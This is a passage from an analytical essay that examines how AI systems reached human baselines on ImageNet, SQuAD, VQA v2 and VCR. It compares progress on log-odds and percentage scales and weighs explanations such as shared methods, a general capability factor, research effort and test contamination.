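On almost every task, the systems answered the whole test but people answered only a small part of it. For six tasks, the human score is based on 100 questions. On one of these, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, that was 3% of the test. People scored 89.0%, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. With so few questions, chance could have moved the human score by about six points in either direction, so the system's lead may not be real.

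The human scores also measure different things. For WiC, a task about word meanings, researchers averaged individuals' scores and got 80.0%. For RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another, they took a majority vote of five people on each question and got 93.6%. If five people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time. People led the systems on WiC even though their score there did not use voting.

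SQuAD changed its method between versions in the same way. Its first human baseline is the score of individual workers. For SQuAD 2.0, the researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and scored the majority answer. They also allowed a minute per question, more than twice as long as before.

Some official answers are wrong, which can lower careful readers' scores more than systems' scores. One BoolQ passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "yes". A person who answers from the passage will lose the point, while a system may have learned a pattern in the data that leads it to the official answer.

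Declerck and colleagues also suspect that low pay reduced the human scores on some tasks. Where pay was known, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Their explanation is plausible, but they offer no experiment that isolates the effect of pay. Using a majority vote, on the other hand, usually makes the human score higher than a typical person's. Without a retest like the one on ImageNet, it is hard to say how far each baseline is off, or in which direction.

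Better reporting would at least show what a baseline means. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also asks for the test conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences from the AI's test. SQuAD's creators reported the workers' pay and pace but not how many of them supplied the answers. Russakovsky and colleagues came closer to this standard in 2014 by reporting the number of annotators and their practice, tools and pace.

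Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for large language models, found that 146 papers reported one and 305 did not. For about two-thirds of these benchmarks, someone else would have to test people before anyone could say when models matched human performance.

### A range in place of a single score

Since people differ so much, an alternative is to measure how long AI takes to go from beginner to expert level. AI Impacts tried this in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020). Five people, all staff of the research group or their friends, took the top-5 test without training. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. For the upper end of the human range, AI Impacts used the 5.1% error of Russakovsky and colleagues' first annotator.

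AlexNet passed the untrained median in 2012 and ResNet passed the trained annotator in 2015, so AI took three years to cross the range between them. Reaching the untrained median had taken more than 14 years, counting from LeNet, a 1998 image classifier. That start date is an assumption, since ImageNet did not yet exist and AI Impacts did not know when the first successful system appeared. Accuracy kept rising for at least five years after 2015, but more slowly.

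The time AI takes to cross the range of human performance varies widely between tasks. AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at English draughts. At the computer game StarCraft, it took about 20 years just to go from beginner to a high professional level.

The three-year figure for ImageNet is uncertain. The five untrained people were not a random sample, and they had no time limit, so their scores depended partly on their patience. AI Impacts also acknowledges that nobody knows how well a highly talented and trained person would do. The table shows when a contest winner first matched each of the human scores mentioned so far.

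| Human baseline | Top-5 error | First winner to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest untrained person | 26% | 2011 (25.8%) |
| Median untrained person | 19% | 2012 (16.4%) |
| Second trained annotator | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Best untrained person | 11% | 2014 (6.7%) |
| First trained annotator | 5.1% | 2015 (3.57%) |
| Either trained annotator correct | 2.4% | 2017 (2.25%) |

The parity date ranges from 2011 to 2017 depending on whose score is used, although all of these people took the same kind of test. Choosing one trained annotator over the other shifts it by two years. The crossing time would also change, to one year if the range started with the best untrained person, or five if it ran from the untrained median to the two annotators' combined score. The first and last rows are the least certain, because the 2011 contest had slightly different categories and the combined score depends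 on only five mistakes.

Scores rise slowly near the top of a test, so a few points in the human baseline can matter even more there. On SQuAD, raising the human F1 by 4.4 points, from the 2016 paper's figure to the leaderboard's, delays parity by ten months. On VQA v2, Sheng and colleagues reported a human score of 84.7%, about four points above the usual baseline. The best system of 2022 scored 84.3%, just short of that. But their figure may come from different questions, on which systems might also have scored higher.

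### Does a fixed baseline need to be accurate?

An inaccurate human baseline can still help researchers see whether systems are improving, as long as the baseline, questions, labels and scoring stay the same every year. Shankar and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Across their 72 models, accuracy on the original labels was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy on the corrected labels, so the original labels ranked the models in nearly the right order.

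This argument justifies keeping the test fixed, but it doesn't justify trusting the parity date, because two systems can be compared without a human score.

Even comparisons between systems can become unreliable when a new kind of system arrives. Volkov and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels raised the accuracy of specialised classifiers by up to 1.2% and that of general-purpose models by 5–6%. The old labels therefore understate how well general-purpose models recognise objects, and comparing their scores with a fixed human baseline makes them look further behind people than they are. The 72 models in the earlier study dated from 2012 to 2018, before these general-purpose models existed.

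The labels also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, about half of Volkov and colleagues' figure. Beyer and colleagues collected new labels and found that the original ones were no longer the best predictors of them.

Selecting only difficult images makes this problem worse, because models also appear to fail on images with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a test of images that models get wrong, have a wrong label. A person or system that recognised every object would therefore match only about 64% of the labels.

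A fixed baseline is least helpful for comparing benchmarks, and a claim about a common trajectory requires that comparison. By the usual baselines, systems took five years from the first contest to match people on ImageNet, but as little as 13 months on SQuAD. If the ImageNet baseline were the second annotator's score instead of the first's, parity would have taken about three years. Against the higher human F1 score, parity on SQuAD took 27 months. Much of the apparent difference in speed between image classification and reading comprehension could therefore come from whom the researchers tested and how they scored them.

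## Do the curves match once they are put on one scale?

Raw scores are hard to compare across benchmarks. A score of 85% is well below the human baseline on ImageNet, equal to it on Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) and above it on VQA v2. Researchers have therefore put the curves on common scales, but how similar the curves look depends on the scale. On the scale that distorts least, systems improved more than twice as fast on SQuAD as on ImageNet.

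### Two published scales

Stanford HAI divides each year's best score by the human baseline:

percentage of human = 100 × best score / human baseline.

Kiela and colleagues measured how much of the original gap between AI and people remains. Contextual AI gives their formula for a system with score X:

(X − human) / |start − human|.

Each curve starts at −1, which represents the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and 0 represents the human baseline. Our World in Data multiplies this scale by 100, so its curves start at −100.

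The table applies both formulas to VCR, which has a human baseline of 85.0%.

| Date | Best score | Percentage of human | Gap scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 44.0% | 52% | −1.00 |
| September 2019 | 66.8% | 79% | −0.44 |
| June 2020 | 70.5% | 83% | −0.35 |
| November 2022 | 75.6% | 89% | −0.23 |
| September 2023 | 81.6% | 96% | −0.08 |
| July 2024 | 85.0% | 100% | 0 |

The gap scale shows how far systems have come since a benchmark's release, but it depends heavily on the starting score. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported an F1 of 20% for a simple baseline and 51.0% for their own model. Against a human F1 of 91.2%, the record of November 2016 (80.4%) is at −0.27 if the curve starts from their model. If they had published only the simple baseline, the same record would be at −0.15. A strong first system therefore makes later progress on a benchmark look slower.

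### What the percentage scale hides

AlexNet's best version had a top-5 accuracy of 84.7% on ImageNet in 2012, compared with 94.9% for the trained annotator. The best VCR system of 2022 scored 75.6%, compared with 85.0% for people. Both systems reached about 89% of the human baseline, so they would look equally close to human performance on Stanford HAI's chart.

Relative to human error rates, AlexNet was much further from human performance than the VCR system was. AlexNet got 15.3% of the images wrong and the annotator got 5.1% wrong, so AlexNet made three times as many errors. The VCR system got 24.4% of the questions wrong and people got 15.0% wrong, so the system made 1.6 times as many errors.

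The same problem affects scores above the human baseline. Stanford HAI explains that a value of 105% means a model performs 5% better than people. By that measure, PaLI was 4% better than people on VQA v2 in 2022, and SENet was 3% better on ImageNet in 2017. But SENet made fewer than half as many errors as the annotator, while PaLI lost only 18% fewer points than people did. ImageNet leaves little room above its human baseline, since a perfect score would be only 105%. A perfect score on VQA v2 would be 124%, although no system can reach it.

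The way a benchmark combines its questions also affects its curve. VCR requires both the right answer and the right reason. *From Recognition to Cognition* reports that the first system picked the right answer 65.1% of the time and, when given the correct answer, picked the right reason 67.3% of the time. Each of these scores was 72% of the human score, but the system's combined score was only 52% of the human one. Scoring the two parts separately would have started the curve much closer to the human line.

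### Log-odds

A scale based on log-odds avoids much of this distortion. If p is the share of questions that a system gets right, its log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A system at 50% has one right answer for every wrong one, and a system at 60% has 1.5. The gain in log-odds is ln(1.5 / 1), or 0.41. A system at 90% has nine right answers for every wrong one, and at 95% it has 19, a gain of ln(19 / 9), or 0.75. The step from 90% to 95% is half as large in percentage points but nearly twice as large in log-odds. That seems reasonable, because it eliminates half of the remaining errors, while the step from 50% to 60% eliminates only a fifth.

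In log-odds, AlexNet was 1.21 below the human baseline on ImageNet, and the 2022 VCR system was 0.60 below the human baseline on VCR. The larger gap took longer to close, at about two and a half years for ImageNet and 20 months for VCR. SENet later exceeded the human baseline on its benchmark by 0.85, and PaLI exceeded the one on its benchmark by 0.25.

Log-odds assume that a score of 100% is possible, which is false for VQA v2 and doubtful for any benchmark with wrong labels. If the highest attainable score on VQA v2 were 90%, replacing 1 − p with 0.9 − p would raise the log-odds gain between SimVLM (80.3%) and PaLI (84.3%) from 0.28 to 0.58. F1 also averages partial credit, so on SQuAD the ratio of "right" to "wrong" is only approximate. Even so, log-odds are a fairer way to compare speeds than percentages of the human baseline.

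### Five benchmarks compared

The table lists the main figures for five benchmarks. The last column gives the gain, in percentage points, during the year after parity.

| Benchmark | Release | First score | Human baseline | Parity date | Time to parity | Gain in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top-5) | 2010 | 71.8% | 94.9% | February 2015 | about 5 years | 1.4 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | June 2016 | 51.0% | 91.2% | September 2018 | 2 years 3 months | 3.4 |
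| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | May 2018 | 66.3% | 89.5% | March 2019 | 10 months | 3.5 |
| VQA v2 | 2017 | 70.3% | 80.8% | 2021 | about 4 years | 3.0 |
| VCR | November 2018 | 44.0% | 85.0% | July 2024 | 5 years 7 months | 0 |

Several entries depend on choices such as which result counts as parity. For ImageNet, choosing ResNet's clearer win in December 2015 would reduce the gain in the next year to about 0.6 points.

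The parity date depends most on the metric for SQuAD 1.1, where using exact match and the lower human baseline moves it back to July 2017. On SQuAD 2.0, a single system passed both human scores on the same day, so the metric doesn't affect the date. The gain for SQuAD 2.0 runs to April 2020, just over a year after parity.

The first score for VQA v2 is the record as of July 2017, because the lists of results used here don't include the benchmark's earliest systems. The true starting point was probably lower.

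AI models reached human parity on VCR's combined score but on only one of its two parts. According to the *Visual Commonsense Reasoning* leaderboard, OV-Grounding scored 91.4% on choosing answers, against 91.0% for people, and 92.8% on choosing reasons, just short of the human 93.0%.

### The same years?

The benchmarks behind Stanford HAI's three dates reached parity in 2015 (ImageNet), 2018 (SQuAD 1.1) and 2021 (VQA v2), according to the table. That is a spread of six years, one year more than in Stanford HAI's dates. With VCR, the spread is more than nine years.

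Whether six years counts as close depends on how far apart the parity dates would be if the tasks had nothing in common. The three benchmarks came out over seven years, from 2010 to 2017, and AI reached human level on them over six. If AI had reached human level on all three at about the same time, the parity dates would be much closer together than the release dates, but they are only slightly closer.

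SQuAD 2.0 and VCR provide a sharper comparison because they came out within six months of each other in 2018. Researchers working on either test could use the same computers and published methods, including BERT. Systems matched people on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019 and on VCR more than five years later.

Stanford HAI dropped VCR and SQuAD 1.1 from its comparison chart in 2025 and added harder tests such as MMMU. VCR has the longest time to parity of the five benchmarks in the table, so removing it makes the remaining older curves look more alike.

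### The same speed?

Times to parity range from 10 months to more than five and a half years, a factor of about seven. Different starting points could explain part of this range, since a benchmark needs less progress if its first system scores close to the human baseline. The next table therefore gives the log-odds distance from the first score to the human baseline and the average distance covered per year.

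| Benchmark | Distance to human baseline | Distance per year |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1.46 | 1.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2.30 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 1.99 | 0.4 |
| VCR | 1.98 | 0.35 |
| VQA v2 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Correcting for the starting point widens the differences. Progress on SQuAD 2.0 was more than ten times as fast as on VQA v2. The VQA v2 figure is probably somewhat low, because the first system scored was already fairly strong and the highest achievable score is below 100%. But progress on the original VQA, which started from 55.4%, was still only about 0.2 a year.

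These speeds also depend less on the choice of human baseline than the time to parity does. Switching from ImageNet's first trained annotator to the second shortens the time to parity from five years to three, but it changes the speed only from 0.4 to 0.35 a year, because a lower baseline also shortens the distance to parity. On SQuAD 1.1, using the lower human F1 cuts the time to parity from 27 months to 17 and raises the speed from 1.0 to 1.3 a year. Using exact match and the leaderboard's baseline gives 1.2. Reading comprehension improved at least twice as fast as image classification under any of these choices, so differences in human baselines don't fully explain the gap in speed.

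ImageNet and VCR are the best evidence for a common speed. Their distances are almost identical, and systems covered them in about 5 and 5.5 years, respectively. But five benchmarks form ten pairs, and one close match among ten could easily be chance. Both tests also involve images, so the match doesn't support the claim that reading comprehension and visual reasoning follow the same path as image classification.

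The newer benchmarks in the table don't consistently fall faster either, although Kiela and colleagues' account suggests they would. The two reading tests fit that account, since SQuAD 2.0 took less than half as long as SQuAD 1.1. Among the tests with images, however, the newest, VCR, took the longest. In 2023 Contextual AI itself noted slightly less steep curves on a newer group of language benchmarks. It attributed this partly to researchers starting to test models with few or no worked examples. The slope of a curve can therefore change even if the models improve at the same pace.

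### The same shape?

Progress curves often look like an S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function. With a ceiling of 100% it is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − m))),

where t is the time, m is the time at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. Rearranging it gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × (t − m).

A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is a straight line in log-odds, so the shape is easy to test. If scores on a benchmark follow such a curve, systems should cover half of the log-odds distance to the human baseline in the first half of the time they take to match it.

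The table compares the record near the middle of each period with the first score and the human baseline. The records are 83.6% for ImageNet (AlexNet without extra data), 85.3% for SQuAD 1.1, 77.1% for SQuAD 2.0, 75.2% for VQA v2 and 72.0% for VCR.

| Benchmark | Share of percentage points gained in the first half | Share of log-odds gained in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51% | 35% |
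| SQuAD 1.1 | 85% | 75% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 47% | 37% |
| VQA v2 | 47% | 43% |
| VCR | 68% | 60% |

SQuAD 1.1 rose much faster early on, and more than half of its log-odds gain came in the first five months. ImageNet made most of its log-odds gain in the second half. VQA v2 comes closest to a straight line by this measure, but only because a slow stretch and a late jump roughly cancel out. The exact shares for ImageNet and VQA v2 are uncertain because some of the dates are known only to the year.

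The shape of ImageNet's curve also depends heavily on the scale. AlexNet's gain in 2012 was the largest in percentage points, but ResNet's in 2015 was larger in log-odds (0.66 against 0.57). Progress slows on a chart of accuracy as systems approach the human baseline, but in log-odds it was still fast when they passed it.

VCR's record rose quickly at first, then slowly, then faster again. It gained 0.94 in log-odds in the first ten months, 0.43 in the next three years and two months, and 0.60 in the last 20 months before parity. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) distinguishes three patterns in record scores: continuous growth, early growth followed by a long halt, and a long halt followed by a burst. It classes ImageNet as continuous growth. VCR roughly combines the other two patterns.

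The curves also differ after systems match human performance. Over the following year, the log-odds rose by about 0.56 on SQuAD 1.1, 0.34 on ImageNet and 0.21 on VQA v2, but did not rise on VCR. There is no sign that curves generally bend at the human baseline, and developers have no reason to stop improving their systems there.

### Why an S-shape is weak evidence

Even if all five curves had been S-shaped, that would be weak evidence of a common process. No score can exceed 100%, so the curve for any benchmark on which systems keep improving must eventually flatten, whatever process drives the improvement.

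The early part of an S-curve would be more informative, but these benchmarks barely show it. Four of the five started above 50%, and VCR started at 44%. If their ceilings are near 100%, the first published systems were already about halfway up, and the slow beginning came before anyone was measuring. The benchmarks mostly show a rise that slows near the top, which many processes besides a logistic curve produce.

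A curve can also flatten before a task is finished. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) rates benchmarks by how well they still separate the leading models, on an index where values near 1 mean that they no longer do. LiveBench, a test for language models, has an index of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79%. The current models have probably stalled short of the maximum score. On Humanity's Last Exam, the leading models are 11.4 points apart, and the index is 0.22.

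In its 2024 report, Stanford HAI suggested that progress on older benchmarks may have stagnated either because AI capabilities had reached a plateau or because researchers had moved on to harder problems. A leaderboard would show a flat line in both cases. Published collections of curves are also selective. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, the AI Index team analysed some 50 benchmarks for one edition and included just over 20, leaving some out because they had seen so little progress.

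Fitting an S to an unfinished curve raises a further problem. To allow for a ceiling below 100%, the formula becomes

score = ceiling / (1 + exp(−k × (t − m))),

where m is now the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling. Well before that midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is nearly the same as

score = ceiling × exp(k × (t − m)).

A higher ceiling and a later midpoint can then cancel each other out, so the early scores are enough to estimate how fast the curve is rising but not where it will level off.

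Two invented benchmarks both have k = 1 per year, but the first has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint at four years, while the second has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at about four and a half years. After two years their scores are 7.2% and 7.5%, a difference smaller than the noise in most tests, so no curve fit could reliably tell them apart at that point. After three years the scores are 16% and 18%, and by the eighth year they are 59% and 97%. If the human baseline is 80%, systems pass it on the second benchmark shortly before the end of the sixth year and never reach it on the first.

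Data from beyond the midpoint help locate the ceiling only if progress keeps following the same curve. By November 2022 the VCR record was 75.6%, far above the midpoint, which can be at most 50%. Extending the log-odds trend of the previous three years would have predicted parity in 2027. Systems reached it in July 2024 because the pace had nearly tripled.

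## What could make different tasks improve alike?

The curves for the five benchmarks differ in speed and shape, but AI systems matched people on all five benchmarks between 2015 and 2024. At least four explanations could account for this, and each predicts something different about the next test.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Shared methods | A task improves soon after a method that worked elsewhere becomes available, so newer benchmarks rise faster |
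| General capability | A model that beats another on one benchmark beats it on all of them, and the curves speed up and slow down together |
| Research effort | Popular benchmarks rise quickly, and scores stall when researchers lose interest |
| Fitting to the test | Scores rise faster on well-known benchmarks than on new tests of the same ability |

These explanations are compatible, and several of them could be partly right.

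### Shared methods

Methods have moved between fields in both directions. Early VQA systems reused VGG, a network built for ImageNet. Transformers and pretraining first succeeded with text, and developers later applied them to images.

The clearest evidence that a shared method raised scores comes from SQuAD. One team added pretraining to an otherwise unchanged system, and its score rose by 0.35 in log-odds, or about 15% of the distance from the first SQuAD score to the human baseline.

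Pretraining reached VQA later and may have mattered more there. The 2021 jump in the record covered about 45% of the log-odds distance between the July 2017 record and the human baseline. However, Alibaba's team also added components for reading text and clocks, so pretraining doesn't account for the whole jump.

The timing fits the explanation less well. BERT appeared in October 2018. Systems matched people on SQuAD 2.0 less than six months later, on VQA about three years later, and on VCR almost six years later. VCR came out a month after BERT, so by this explanation systems should have matched people on it quickly.

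The delay plausibly arose because BERT accepts only text, so developers needed a way to feed images into a transformer, and images paired with sentences for pretraining. But if the delay can be anything from six months to six years, the explanation fits almost any pair of curves and does little to predict when the next task will improve.

A shared method also helps only with the parts of a task it addresses. DROP, the reading test with arithmetic, came out five months after BERT, and the best existing systems still scored an F1 of 32.7% on it.

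### From one model per task to one model for many

Until about 2022, most record-holding models were specialised, so progress on one benchmark did not automatically change the record on another. For example, ResNet could not answer a question about a paragraph, and nlnet, a former SQuAD record holder, could not process a photograph. The older curves are therefore partly independent, although the teams borrowed one another's methods.

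Many of the tests are now used to evaluate the same models. GPT-5.2, for example, has scores on MMMU, ARC-AGI-2 and ClockBench. The release of one better model can therefore change several records on the same day, and those changes are not independent evidence of a trend.

Release schedules can also make parity dates fall closer together than they otherwise would. Suppose a developer's unreleased models match people on one benchmark in February and on another in September, and the developer releases a new model in October. Both benchmarks would have a parity date in October, although the developer's models reached human level on them seven months apart.

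If a model family's scores on two tests rise together, that does not mean much, because any two quantities that grow over time are correlated. It is more informative to check whether a model that does unusually well for its time on one test also does so on the other.

Abilities can also develop separately within one model. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares matched training runs with and without visual content. The runs with images scored higher in some categories, including coding and commonsense reasoning, but average scores on 15 text benchmarks were almost the same. Larger models scored much higher with or without images. Scores on text and image tests could therefore rise together because developers build larger models, even if seeing better does not make a model read better.

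### A general capability factor

The same models are now evaluated on many tests, so researchers can check whether a single number, called a general capability factor, accounts for most of the differences in their scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated such a factor from results collected by Epoch AI.

The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gave each AI model a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which is high if its questions are all about equally difficult. The predicted score is

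score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In log-odds the formula becomes

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α × (C − D).

Nobody knows C or D in advance, so the method estimates them together. Because only the difference between them matters, one benchmark can serve as a fixed point. Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

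Suppose model A scores 83% on WinoGrande. Its log-odds are ln(0.83 / 0.17), or about 1.6, so its capability is 1.6. It also scores 14% on a harder test with a slope of 2. Its log-odds on that test are −1.8. Dividing by the slope puts A's capability 0.9 below the test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 2.5. Model B has taken only the harder test and scored 57%. Its log-odds are 0.3, which puts its capability 0.15 above 2.5, at 2.65. The formula therefore predicts that B would score 93% on WinoGrande.

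The harder test is invented, but 1.60 and 2.65 are the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 and for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so a computer searches for the values whose predictions are closest to the data. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer results but uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores about 150.

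Benchmark scores can rise at different speeds even if they all depend on one general factor. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models grew by 0.55 a year. At that rate, the log-odds would rise by 0.55 a year on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 1.1 on one with a slope of 2. Different speeds are therefore weak evidence against a general factor. Differences in how models rank from one benchmark to another are better evidence, because if there were a general factor, the more capable of two models should score higher on every benchmark, apart from noise.

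Changes of pace should also appear on all benchmarks at once, except those that are far too easy or far too hard. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of capability growth roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. This evidence is only suggestive, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

The formula accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores. That is a good fit for such a simple method, but some of it is unsurprising, because newer models do better on most tests and some tests are harder than others. A good fit doesn't show that the models have one underlying ability, because developers can improve many separate abilities at once with more computing power. Within families of Meta's Llama models trained in the same way, ten times as much computation raised estimated capability by about 0.4. The general factor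 may largely measure what bigger training runs and shared methods have achieved, in which case it isn't a rival explanation.

The study is indirect evidence about the original three tasks, because its main analysis uses only data from 2023 onwards and its 38 benchmarks do not include ImageNet, SQuAD or VQA.

### More than one dimension

Some models consistently score higher or lower on certain tests than the general factor predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

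They also describe a 2025 analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI. He used principal component analysis to look for the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination corresponded roughly to general capability. The second distinguished models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

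The single scale has more problems when people are added to it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab treated groups such as "average humans" and "domain experts" as extra test-takers. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people were rated more capable than experts. Most of the scores for average people were from common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for models, so those scores counted as success on difficult problems. The Lab removed eight benchmarks to restore the expected order. It attributes part of the problem to missing data, since nobody had given average people the hardest tests.

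A version with four abilities followed in August 2026. Each benchmark has its own weights w for a test-taker's four abilities a, a difficulty d, and a score g that guessing would earn. The predicted score is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d.

The formula adds up the weighted abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The table shows the four abilities that emerged and how the best models compared with people.

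| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, and VPCT (physics in pictures) | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
| Carrying out long tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
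| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, for lack of recent scores |

The four-ability version predicted held-back scores much better than a single scale did, which is strong evidence that one number is not enough. The evidence for these particular four abilities is weaker, because only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores.

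Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis settled on two different sets of abilities, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases usually improve on their predecessors. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below average people on fluid intelligence.

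*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defined the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores. Its system, ADeLe, has 18 scales, including verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. Each scale has written criteria for rating how much of the ability a question demands, from level 0 to level 5 or above. GPT-4o applied the criteria to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

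A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. To keep other weaknesses from distorting the result, Zhou and colleagues counted only questions that demanded no more on any other scale than on the one being measured. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

Across the 15 models tested, knowledge seemed to depend mostly on the size of the model, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Two tasks can therefore improve at different times in the same series of models if one depends on knowledge and the other on reasoning. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, adds that newer models usually beat older ones but not on every ability.

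The scales also help predict which questions a model will get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it missed, ADeLe's predictions rank them in the right order about 84% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 75% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A version with six scales instead of 18 performed about as well.

The ADeLe Team argues that methods like Ho and colleagues' depend too much on which models are in the data. These methods look for abilities that explain differences between models, so they miss any ability that all the models have or that none has. The team notes that earlier studies of language models found one, two or three factors. The objection does not rule out a strong general factor, but it is a good reason not to read much into the exact number of factors.

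### Where visual ability falls

None of these analyses has a separate dimension for vision. In Burnham's analysis, vision belongs to the second component, along with mathematics and coding. The four-ability version groups VPCT with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Models often receive those puzzles as text, so the group may reflect skill with unfamiliar problems more than skill with pictures.

ADeLe covers only text. Its closest scale to visual reasoning is spatio-physical reasoning, which concerns the positions and movements of objects, and most ADeLe questions don't require that ability.

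The four-ability version puts the tests most similar to SQuAD and to visual reasoning tests under different abilities. BoolQ, a reading test, falls under older question answering, while VPCT falls under fluid intelligence. This is some evidence against a common path, but the older tests may be grouped together because of their age rather than because they all involve reading.

Direct tests suggest that a model's general capability is a poor predictor of its visual ability, so vision needs its own scale. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) used pictures of simple shapes to test models on seven perceptual skills taken from a psychological test. Models did significantly worse than people, and their scores dropped as the problems got larger. This is consistent with the low scores on ClockBench, although the models tested were from 2025 and later ones may do better.

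### Research effort

Benchmarks may also improve alike because researchers work hard on all of them. SQuAD had a public leaderboard, took little compute to train on, and drew entries from dozens of teams. Skills that get less attention can lag for years. Alibaba's team worked on reading clocks in 2021, but general models still did badly on ClockBench in March 2026.

A lack of effort can also hide progress. The eight benchmarks that best define older question answering in the four-ability analysis have no scores from models released after mid-2024. Most models in the data had already reached about 90% on them, and developers had stopped using them.

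More entries also raise the record by luck alone. If the scores of 20 equally good systems vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the best will be about 0.9 points above the average. Luck can therefore decide a close contest. The first system to pass the human F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 did so by 0.02 points.

It is hard to say how much of the overall rise is due to effort, because researchers are also drawn to benchmarks on which a method has started to work. A convincing test would measure effort separately, for example by counting submissions or tracking spending, and check whether it increases before the scores do.

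ImageNet, SQuAD and VQA are well known partly because so many teams worked on them. If effort drives progress, a common trajectory among them may not extend to tasks that few people work on.

### Fitting to the test

Scores can also rise because systems adapt to a particular benchmark. They may learn shortcuts, as they did on SQuAD and VQA, or benefit from contamination, where test items or close copies of them were in the training data, so a model can recall answers without working them out. A model that has memorised 10% of the questions and can answer 60% of the rest scores 64%.

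Contamination is an unlikely cause of the early parity dates on ImageNet and SQuAD, because the organisers kept the test answers secret. It is a greater risk for newer models, which train on large amounts of internet text, but it would have to be extensive to explain the largest gains. The record on MMMU rose from 59% to 88.2%. To produce that rise by memorisation alone, the later model would have had to memorise about 71% of the questions the earlier one missed.

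New questions written in the same way as the old ones provide a better check. In Shankar and colleagues' retest, the best model lost about six points on ImageNetV2, while people did about as well as before. The model had apparently adapted somewhat to the original photographs, but most of its accuracy carried over to the new ones.

ADeLe offers an indirect measure of contamination across 20 benchmarks. One of its scales, atypicality, rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in other tests. Models did worse on more atypical questions, as expected if they had memorised some of the common ones. However, atypical questions also tended to be harder in other ways, so the result does not show how much memorisation contributed. The ratings are also based on GPT-4o's judgment, not a search of the models' training data.

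Ho and colleagues looked more broadly for signs that developers fit their models to the test. They split 19 benchmarks created in 2024 or later into nine on which at least one major developer had published a score and ten on which none had. If developers were tuning their models to the tests they report, or publishing only flattering results, the models should look more capable on the first nine.

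They did, but only by 0.12 units of capability, or two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the same benchmarks produced a gap that large about a fifth of the time, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With so few benchmarks, the test could also miss a modest effect, and it can't rule out contamination. Questions from benchmarks that no developer reports on may still be in the training data, which would raise scores in both groups.

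## Does the pattern hold beyond these three kinds of task?

In image classification, reading comprehension and visual question answering, systems matched the human baseline within about six years of the benchmark's release. Three cases are weak evidence about other tasks, and how people chose them may weaken the evidence further.

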